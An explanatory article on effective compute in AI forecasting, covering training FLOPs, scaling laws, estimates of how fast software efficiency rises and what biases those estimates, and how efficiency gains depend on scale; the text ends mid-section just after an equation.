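# Effective compute in AI forecasting, and the governance of computing power spread across countries

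## What is effective compute?

Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system, multiplied by a factor for how well the developer's algorithms and data turn computing power into capability. Many of the best-known quantitative forecasts of AI progress are based on projections of it. The forecaster assumes a level of effective compute at which AI systems could do a given kind of work, then estimates when training will reach that level. Computing power is reasonably concrete, since it is a count of operations on physical hardware, but nobody observes the efficiency factor directly, and it causes most of the difficulty.

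### Counting operations

The hardware side is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, a definition also used in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The training program feeds it text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The number of operations is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling both quadruples the compute.

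Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind published models, puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also finds that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These figures count physical compute, meaning operations actually performed, and don't adjust for better methods. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, that people also use "compute" to mean a processor's speed in operations per second, or the chips themselves.

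Developers use training compute for the run that produces the finished model, experiment compute to test research ideas beforehand, and inference compute to run the model afterwards. People usually mean the final training run when they talk about the compute "behind" a model, but that run is a small part of what the model cost to develop. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went into the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often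 than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the actual operations.

Effective compute, as usually defined, covers only training and leaves out inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it runs. This omission matters now that developers train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, because these models do better on hard problems when they have more inference compute. Training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. Jones (2021) found that, in a simple board game, ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times the compute used during play. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on AI-driven research and its consequences, cites this result in its own estimates. Two systems with the same effective training compute can therefore perform quite differently,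 depending on how much inference compute each uses.

### Why the count matters: scaling laws

A raw count of operations is useful because researchers can use it to predict a language model's loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token. They call this empirical relationship a scaling law. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) recounts that the first large study of scaling laws in language models found that loss falls approximately as a power law in the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the total training compute.

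A power law in compute has the form

L ∝ C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the training compute and b a small positive number. Multiplying C by ten then cuts the loss by the same proportion wherever one starts. With b = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, the cut is about 11%, and that holds for the step from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP as much as for the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The second step takes ten thousand times as many extra operations as the first and buys the same proportional improvement.

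This is why forecasting models work in logarithms. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and progress is naturally measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, rather than in fixed numbers of operations. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that another factor of ten may correspond to the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. His comparison is an impression rather than a measurement, but it illustrates the differences in skill that forecasters hope orders of magnitude will track.

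Loss has fallen predictably with compute over six orders of magnitude of model size, according to Bengio and colleagues, who stress that this is an observed pattern and could break down beyond the range of experience. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish "performance", a hard metric such as loss that improves continuously, from "capabilities", the problems a model can solve in the world, which may appear abruptly. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. The common claim that capability rises predictably with compute is therefore shorthand for the weaker claim that loss falls predictably and capability has tended to follow.

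### Shifting the curve

A model's performance depends on more than the number of operations used to train it. After the first scaling laws, researchers found that developers had been dividing their compute badly, with too many parameters and too little text. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed much larger models that had used the same compute on fewer tokens. The improvement came from learning how to divide compute better, with no change in hardware.

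The standard picture of such gains, given in an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, is a graph with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Each method produces a rising line, and a better method shifts the line to the left because each level of capability takes less compute. The size of that shift is the gain in software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms and data cut the training compute that a given capability requires. The shift can also be read vertically, as more capability for the same compute. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of exam-style questions. Amodei describes the horizontal shift in terms of money. In his example, an innovation that is a 2x "compute multiplier" lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task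 for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the idea exactly, under the name compute-equivalent gain. For an old training method A and a new one A′, the gain is the number f(C) such that A′ with compute C/f(C) matches the performance of A with compute C. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 10²³, the gain at that point is ten. Writing the gain as a function of C allows it to differ between small and large training runs, which it may well do. In the simple picture, the gain is constant and the two lines are parallel, so one number S describes the whole shift.

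Effective compute then follows:

E = S × C

Here C is the physical training compute and S is software efficiency relative to a stated base year or method, for which S = 1. Effective compute, E, is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same model with the base year's methods. A figure for effective compute is therefore meaningless without a stated base, just as a price "in real terms" is meaningless without a base year. If the lines really are parallel, changing the base multiplies every value of E by the same constant, so comparisons are unaffected.

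S also depends on how capability is measured. A training set rich in computer code will reduce the compute needed to reach a given score on a programming test more than on a history test. If the old method could never reach the capability, as when a text-only model is asked to read images, the ratio has no finite value. Forecasters sensibly get around this by using loss or a broad average of tests, but S still depends on which measure they choose.

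"Software efficiency" is a more accurate term than "algorithmic efficiency" or "algorithmic progress", which much of the literature uses, because algorithms in the narrow sense are only part of what has changed. These include changes to the training procedure and to the network's design, such as the move in language modelling from the older LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all current models use. Developers have also moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often machine-written data, and the Epoch AI essay argues that better data may account for most of the measured gains.

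### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-2 produced grammatical text that mostly meant nothing, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about law, science and programming. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the two models as a worked example. It cites Epoch AI's estimates that training GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP of physical compute and training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11,000 times as much.

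For the software side, suppose that efficiency tripled every year for four years. That is 3⁴, or 81. Multiplying,

11,000 × 81 ≈ 900,000

which is nearly six orders of magnitude. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, about 4.0 orders from hardware and 1.9 from software, and this is the other convenience of working in them: a forecaster can project the two contributions separately and add them up.

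The threefold rate is an assumption based on a central estimate from earlier research, and nobody measured it on these two models. Bengio and colleagues put the range from that research at two to six times a year, and the answer changes considerably across that range.

| Assumed yearly gain in software efficiency | Gain over four years | Growth in effective compute, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Orders of magnitude |
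|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 16× | about 180,000× | 5.2 |
| 3× | 81× | about 900,000× | 6.0 |
| 6× | 1,296× | about 14,000,000× | 7.2 |

A software gain of 81 times also seems too high here, because GPT-3, which came between the two models, seems to have brought no major algorithmic innovation over GPT-2, and GPT-4 reportedly finished training by August 2022, seven months before its release. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore puts the software gain at 5 to 50 times and the total between 10⁵ and 10⁶, though the low end multiplies out to about 55,000. But these figures leave out most of what developers do to a model after its main training run, such as teaching it to hold a conversation. Anthropic informally estimates that this post-training work adds a further threefold gain a year, and the paper uses that estimate to raise the total to roughly ten million. The example is best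 taken as an illustration of the method, and its result is uncertain by about an order of magnitude.

Effective compute is a hypothetical quantity. At the threefold rate, GPT-4's effective compute relative to GPT-2's methods is about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the physical compute of the largest training run that Epoch AI lists. Nobody is going to check this figure by training a model as capable as GPT-4 with 2019 methods.

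### Catching up and moving ahead

"Algorithmic progress" also refers to two different things. One is catch-up progress, which is how much less compute it takes this year to reach a capability level that a developer reached last year. The other is how far the frontier, the best that anyone can do, advances because of better methods.

Pilz and colleagues treat these as two effects of a single improvement. Their measure differs slightly from effective compute because it starts from dollars and so includes the falling price of hardware. Performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment, f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. When either function improves, a given performance requires less investment, which they call the access effect, and a given investment yields more performance, which they call the performance effect. For example, the access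 effect cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Shared gains in software efficiency do not necessarily help followers catch up with leaders. Suppose software efficiency triples in a year for everyone. A follower with a constant compute budget gains a factor of three in effective compute, while a leader who also expands physical compute fivefold gains a factor of fifteen. The follower can now do things that were out of reach a year ago, but the leader's relative advantage in effective compute has grown fivefold. The exception is a task on which performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost no room to improve while followers catch up.

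The rates for the two questions can also differ, because a follower can use methods that a leader cannot. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that the Epoch AI essay cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, a thirty- to forty-fold reduction. But someone first had to train the teacher with the full amount of compute, so the reduction is much better evidence of how quickly followers can catch up than of how fast the frontier moves. Developers appear to distill rivals' models too. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, a follower needs no training compute,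 only enough inference compute to run the model, and the developer cannot take the release back.

The two factors in E = S × C differ in how easily governments can track them. Chips are physical goods that sit in buildings and draw power, and outsiders can at least estimate how many exist and who has them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five leading developers. Software efficiency is knowledge, which spreads through publications, rumours and the behaviour of released models, so a government that monitors only chips misses changes in software efficiency.

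## How fast is software efficiency rising, and how is it measured?

Most estimates suggest that the software efficiency of language models rises threefold to tenfold a year, though some published figures fall well outside that range and all are highly uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual method of estimating these gains to how economists measure productivity. Economists work out how much of a country's economic growth is explained by extra capital and labour, and call the remainder productivity growth. Similarly, AI researchers work out how much of the improvement in capability is explained by extra training compute, and attribute the remainder to software. Any error in measuring compute or capability therefore carries over into the software estimate.

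To measure how fast software efficiency is rising, researchers need to know how much compute each model in a dataset took to train, how capable it is and when it came out. They can then estimate a yearly rate in two main ways.

### Fixing a capability level

The older method measures how the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability changes over time. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) recounts that Hernandez and Brown used it in 2020 to track how much less compute it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on ImageNet. In practice, researchers choose a narrow band of capability because two models rarely have exactly the same score. They start with the first model to reach the band, then include only later models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. They plot the logarithm of these models' training compute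 against their release dates and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the yearly rate at which the compute requirement falls.

Four invented models in the same band show the arithmetic.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 10²⁵ | yes (first in the band) |
| B | January 2024 | 2 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| C | July 2024 | 4 × 10²⁴ | no |
| D | January 2025 | 3 × 10²³ | yes |

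Model C drops out because model B had already reached the band with less compute. With three evenly spaced records, the slope depends only on the first and the last. Compute fell between them by a factor of 33 in two years, or about 5.8 per year. If outsiders had underestimated model D's training compute, and it really took 9 × 10²³ FLOP, correcting that one entry would nearly halve the rate, to 3.3 per year.

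Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ran this calculation on real models. Across ten capability bands, the yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. They put the result in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. One of their examples shows why. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

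Some of the highest figures in circulation come from Aaron Scher's December 2025 estimate, one of several that Epoch AI lists. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from an index that averages ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Using models from March 2023 to September 2025, he fitted a line at each of twelve capability thresholds. The slopes ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year.

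- The 16x figure is the median of the twelve slopes.
- The 60x figure (57x before rounding) is an average of the slopes in logarithms, weighted by how much Scher trusted each threshold.
- The 44x figure is the same weighted average without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. A critic had objected that the developers of these two models made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, which would set the starting points too high.

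The median is the better summary, and it stayed at 16x when Scher removed the two models. The weighted average depends heavily on the threshold with the 30,000x slope and would be only about 25x without it. Scher's overall judgement is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

These rates measure catch-up progress and fully include distilled models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year. The top of that range matches Scher's weighted average, so it is a rate for developers catching up to the leaders.

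### Fitting a model of compute and date

The second method uses all the models at once. In its simplest form the researcher fits the equation

ln L = a − b ln C − g t

This is the scaling law in logarithms, with the same L, C and b, plus a term for the date t in years. The number g is how fast the loss falls each year when compute stays constant. A year of better software lowers ln L by g. Multiplying compute by a factor S lowers it by b ln S. Setting the two equal gives the yearly gain in software efficiency:

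S = e^(g/b)

With b = 0.05 and g = 0.055, the gain is e^1.1, or about threefold. If b, the effect of compute, were really 0.1, the same g would mean a gain of only 1.7 times, so an error in b can make the estimate for software badly wrong.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted a model of this general kind to about a hundred computer-vision systems. It found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or about 2.5x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, did the same for language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on two standard collections of text. Its equation gives parameters and data separate exponents and rates of improvement. Its central estimate of 3x a year became the standard figure, and the worked example from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used it. The 95% interval,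 recalculated on updated data, runs from 1.5x to 64x. The paper is now mostly of historical interest, since it covers only pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, and its data end before reasoning models appeared.

Ho and Denain's 2025 paper replaced loss with a broad capability score. Single benchmarks don't work for measuring long trends, because a test that separates one year's models is often too easy a year or two later. The paper instead fitted a common scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In its statistical model, a system's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. Old and new models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided that enough models in between were tested on both sets.

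They then assume that

capability = k ln C + q

where k is the effect of compute and q the quality of a model's software. They estimate k first, from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Software is constant within a family, so the slope reflects compute alone. Only three families had enough data, all of them from Meta, and the average k was 0.168. With k in hand they could calculate q for every model, and among non-distilled models at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

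Estimates differ widely across the three model families. LLaMA 2 alone implies 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 alone implies 20x, and the intervals together run from 1x (no progress) to 50x. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gives 20x, with a 95% interval from 7x to 40x. Estimating the slope k from all models together gives only 2.7x at the frontier of capability, because this method attributes some of the gains from software to compute. The paper's estimates range from 2.7x to 20x because compute and software have improved together, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

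In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of about 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each 1% increase in training compute was associated with a horizon about 0.45% longer. Dividing 1.19 by 0.45 gives growth in effective compute of about 2.6 a year on the same scale. Subtracting the growth in physical compute leaves 1.265 for software, or about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x. Time horizons include gains from post-training, which the 2024 paper left out, but the effect of compute is again estimated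 from very few model families.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer, lower estimate of 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x, by pooling four earlier estimates. The figure mainly concerns inference, because Tadepalli wants to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run. Its main input is the price of open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the compute needed to run such a model fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, though this is based on a small set of models over a short period. The other three inputs concern training and pull the average down. The pooled estimate is therefore a useful comparison, but not quite the software efficiency in E = S × C.

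| Estimate | What it uses | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Loss and date, pre-training only | 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main approach | Capability scale, effect of compute from model families | 6x | 1x–50x (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Capability scale, all models | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, fixed capability | Record-breakers in ten bands | 10x (median) | 2x–400x (all bands) |
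| Scher, 2025 | Record-breakers at twelve thresholds | 16x (median) | 2x–30,000x (all thresholds) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5x | 2x–37x (95%) |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates, mainly inference | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 and the 2025 paper, reviewed most of this evidence in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His best guess is that software efficiency rises about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though he admits that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 implies only 2x to 5x a year. Ho is somewhat reassured that quite different approaches all allow for gains of several times a year. But the approaches share many of their weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

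### What could bias the estimates

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, so most datasets rely on outside estimates. Errors in these estimates are a particular problem for the fixed-capability method, which uses the lowest figure in each band. An underestimate can therefore set a false record, while an overestimate usually drops out of the calculation. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year because of a few wrong entries. Missing models can also distort the result. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but nobody had a good enough estimate of how much it used, so Grok 3 became the starting point. GPT-4 was the first model in the data to pass the four lowest thresholds, although weaker models that used less compute had probably passed some of them before. Both gaps make the later fall in compute look steeper.

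The statistical method has a different problem. The 2024 paper assumed that software quality depends only on the date, so all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that if developers with better methods also train on more data, the regression counts the benefit of their methods as an effect of data, and the estimate of software progress is too low. If they instead use less data because they need less to stay ahead, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and data was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

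Some evidence supports the second case. Experiments that keep the method fixed give an exponent for data of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper's regression found about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the paper may have overstated the rate by a factor of about nine. Dividing the logarithm of the whole 3x estimate by nine would leave a gain of only about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. It concerns only the data half of the equation, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap in exponents to the scale of the models in its dataset.

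Estimating the effect of compute within model families, as both later papers do, avoids much of this problem because methods don't vary inside a family, but it raises a smaller one. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the larger models had more parameters but no more data, and their extra compute improved performance less than it could have. This leads to underestimating the effect of compute and overestimating the effect of software. Whitfill and colleagues correct for this by calculating the least compute that could have reached the same loss with the best split between parameters and data, and their straight-line fit improves. Ho and colleagues make no such correction, and they could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave them such a high rate. The shared text may be part of the reason.

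Post-training compute is mostly missing from the public record. When a developer uses more compute for post-training and outsiders count only pre-training, capability rises with no recorded increase in compute, so the whole improvement looks like software efficiency, though only some of it is. Epoch AI's list includes estimates that single post-training techniques are usually worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and that the early reasoning models gained about 10x on science and mathematics tests. These gains come from particular innovations, and adding them to a yearly rate would require knowing how often such innovations occur. Ho and colleagues also find that frontier capability has grown almost twice as fast since about April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models, so a single rate fitted to the whole period averages two rather different rates of growth.

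Reasoning models make the comparison even harder because they use more compute when they run. Scher checked his trend on two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it generated about seven times as many tokens on the same tests, so part of the compute saved in training was shifted to inference.

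Developers may train models for the benchmarks that researchers use to measure capability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models did better on the first group by 0.12 units, on a scale where the frontier advances 0.55 units a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but the test would miss a bias common to both groups, such as faster progress on tasks that are easy to mark than on ordinary work.

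### How much of the gain comes from data

A rate of 10x a year is hard to reconcile with the visible changes in the models. It implies about a million-fold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years later. DeepSeek-V3 has a more efficient design and tracks word positions differently, but it is still a transformer. Anson Ho doubts that architecture and training algorithms can account for a gain that large.

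Better data could make up much of the difference. Ho credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best version of this argument. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic (machine-written) text, and they now aim much of their data at the tasks they want models to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on simulated environments where models practise tasks. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi models, small systems trained largely on synthetic text, as an example of how far better data can improve a model.

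Efficiency gains from synthetic data and distillation also look larger than they are, because researchers normally count only the compute for the final model. DistilBERT's saving, for example, leaves out the compute for the larger model that produced its training material. For the field as a whole, part of the apparent gain is compute that was spent on another model.

The main reason to doubt this explanation is that estimated rates stay high when researchers try to exclude distilled models. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6x without known distilled models and about 5x with them. If distillation caused most of the measured progress, including these models should have raised the estimate. But the exclusion relies on public information, and developers rarely say how they made their training data. Ho thinks, for example, that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, a frontier model, from GPT-4.5.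 The 2024 paper did attribute most progress to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result. So there is decent evidence that data plays a large role, but its exact share is poorly established.

A rival explanation is that a few older innovations bring larger gains as developers scale up. Ho thinks both play a part. He leans towards data for recent progress, because capabilities kept improving in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and innovations whose gains grow with scale can't explain improvement at a constant scale.

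*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. Targeted data and post-training are likely causes, because developers can easily generate and check mathematical training problems. The stable results are evidence against applying one rate of software progress to every capability, although scores near the maximum on an easy benchmark could hide some of the gains.

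### Growth in physical compute

Estimates of physical compute agree much better than estimates of software efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5x a year for six decades, and that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5x a year for the last decade. Together they nearly account for the growth of the largest training runs, about 4x a year over the same decade. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if training compute for frontier language models continued to grow at its faster rate of fivefold a year until 2030, the most compute-intensive models would use about 3,000 times more training compute than current ones.

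*From AGI to ASI* multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5, 2.5 and, for software, 3, then rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. This estimate depends heavily on the software rate. If physical compute grows 5x a year, software accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale when it improves 3x a year, and almost 60% when it improves 10x. With the same growth in physical compute, Ho's 80% interval of 2x to 50x for software means effective compute would grow 10x to 250x a year.

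## Do efficiency gains reach small computers as well as large ones?

The formula E = S × C uses one value of S for everyone, so a university lab and a frontier developer get the same multiplier from the same methods. This is probably wrong for some of the most important innovations. Experiments suggest that moving from the LSTM to the transformer saves far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, but better data seems to help small models at least as much as large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that earlier estimates of software progress mostly left out such differences.

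An innovation is scale-dependent if its efficiency gain changes with the amount of training compute. A scale-independent innovation that halves the compute needed for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP also halves it for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Most innovations bring small gains

The main experimental evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper by researchers mostly at MIT. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In each ablation, they removed or replaced one component and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

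| Component | Change tested | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function (applied inside each layer) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17x |
| Position encoding (tracks word order) | sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44x |
| Normalisation (keeps values in a stable range) | after each layer to before it | 1.87x |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67x |
| Learning-rate schedule (how fast weights change over a run) | three common schedules | under 1.05x |

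The savings from individual components don't multiply when the components are combined. When the researchers reverted four components together, the model needed only 1.33x more compute, while multiplying the separate results gives 3.55x. For the change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, they measured a gain of 7.9x, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x. They suggest that components in a modern model depend on each other, so removing one hurts performance more than lacking it did in an older model. The combined figures are rough, since using individual training curves instead of fitted lines changes 1.33x to 2.7x and 7.9x to 5.9x. A small developer that adopts every published improvement should still expect to save much less than the separate figures suggest.

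### The transformer's advantage grows with compute

The researchers then trained each design at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. The researchers fitted a power law to each design's loss after subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent b, which measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls with compute, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with the four older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

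The later improvements to the transformer therefore seem to save nearly the same proportion of compute at any scale, while the transformer's own advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted lines to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gap of about 77 times, similar to the 60 times from the 2024 regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether a network's design can change the scaling exponent. Several found little effect, but a 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

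The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla correction, which replaced the first scaling laws' advice to put most additional compute into parameters. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the old and new recommendations produce almost equally good models. The new one saves 3.7x in compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18x at 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the paper's formula. The old recommendation was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models, so researchers with little compute can also be misled about what works at scale.

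### How far the results extrapolate

To explain progress between 2012 and 2023, the researchers extended their lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. The gains there are

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

or 3,360 before rounding. The 352x comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, the 3.7x from the Chinchilla correction and the 2.6x from everything else. Most of that last factor is an assumed 2x from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

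At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period is only about 20x. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved about 32x in ten years. Someone training models at that scale may therefore have benefited more from cheaper chips than from better algorithms.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Judging by model size and number of tokens, the largest experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate assumes that the lines stay straight for another five orders of magnitude. When the researchers varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so their importance is better established than its size.

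The main worry is that the LSTM's measured exponent may understate how well LSTMs can scale. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each design and checked that an LSTM with one layer did better than one with two. But few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning to scale transformers, so better settings might give the LSTM a steeper line and shrink the gap.

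Figures from earlier versions of the paper still circulate. For example, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, quotes 91x for the transformer at 2017 compute levels and a total of 21,400x by 2025. It also argues that the paper underestimates scale dependence, because the gain from mixture-of-experts models may grow with compute. It cites two studies that both find such growth but differ on the size of the gain. One estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP.

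### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

If efficiency depends on scale, the single number S has to become a function of the compute used in the run:

E = S(C) × C

Two invented methods show what this does to a yearly rate. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls with an exponent of 0.06 for the old method and 0.09 for the new one, and that they perform equally well at 10¹⁴ FLOP. With more compute, the new method pulls ahead. To match it, the old method needs 10¹⁴ × (C/10¹⁴)^1.5 FLOP, because 0.09/0.06 = 1.5. Dividing by C gives the new method's efficiency:

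S(C) = (C/10¹⁴)^0.5

The gain is 10x at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 1,000x at 10²⁰ FLOP. Suppose a developer makes one improvement to the new method, worth 2x at every scale, and discovers nothing else. Each run then performs like one with twice the compute, so the improvement is worth 2^1.5, or about 2.8x, relative to the old method. Suppose the developer then quadruples its training compute every year.

| Year | Physical compute (FLOP) | Efficiency relative to the old method | Efficiency relative to the new method |
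|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 283x | 2x |
| 1 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 566x | 2x |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,131x | 2x |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2,263x | 2x |

Software efficiency doubles every year when measured against the old method but doesn't rise when measured against the new one. Both measurements are correct, and the doubling comes entirely from growth in compute. A competitor that uses the same methods but stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP remains at 283x relative to the old method.

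*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar example from its own estimates. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows at the historical rate, efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and 0% relative to ordinary transformers. The growth rate of effective compute therefore depends on the base year too. In the invented example, effective compute grows eightfold a year relative to the old method and fourfold relative to the new one. A forecaster who used the old method as the base and treated the extra doubling as steady software progress would wrongly expect it to continue after compute stopped growing.

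### If training compute stops growing

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper mainly about whether AI can accelerate its own development, takes scale dependence to an extreme. The usual model is P = S × C, where P is an index of capability. The appendix replaces it with

P = min(S, C) × C

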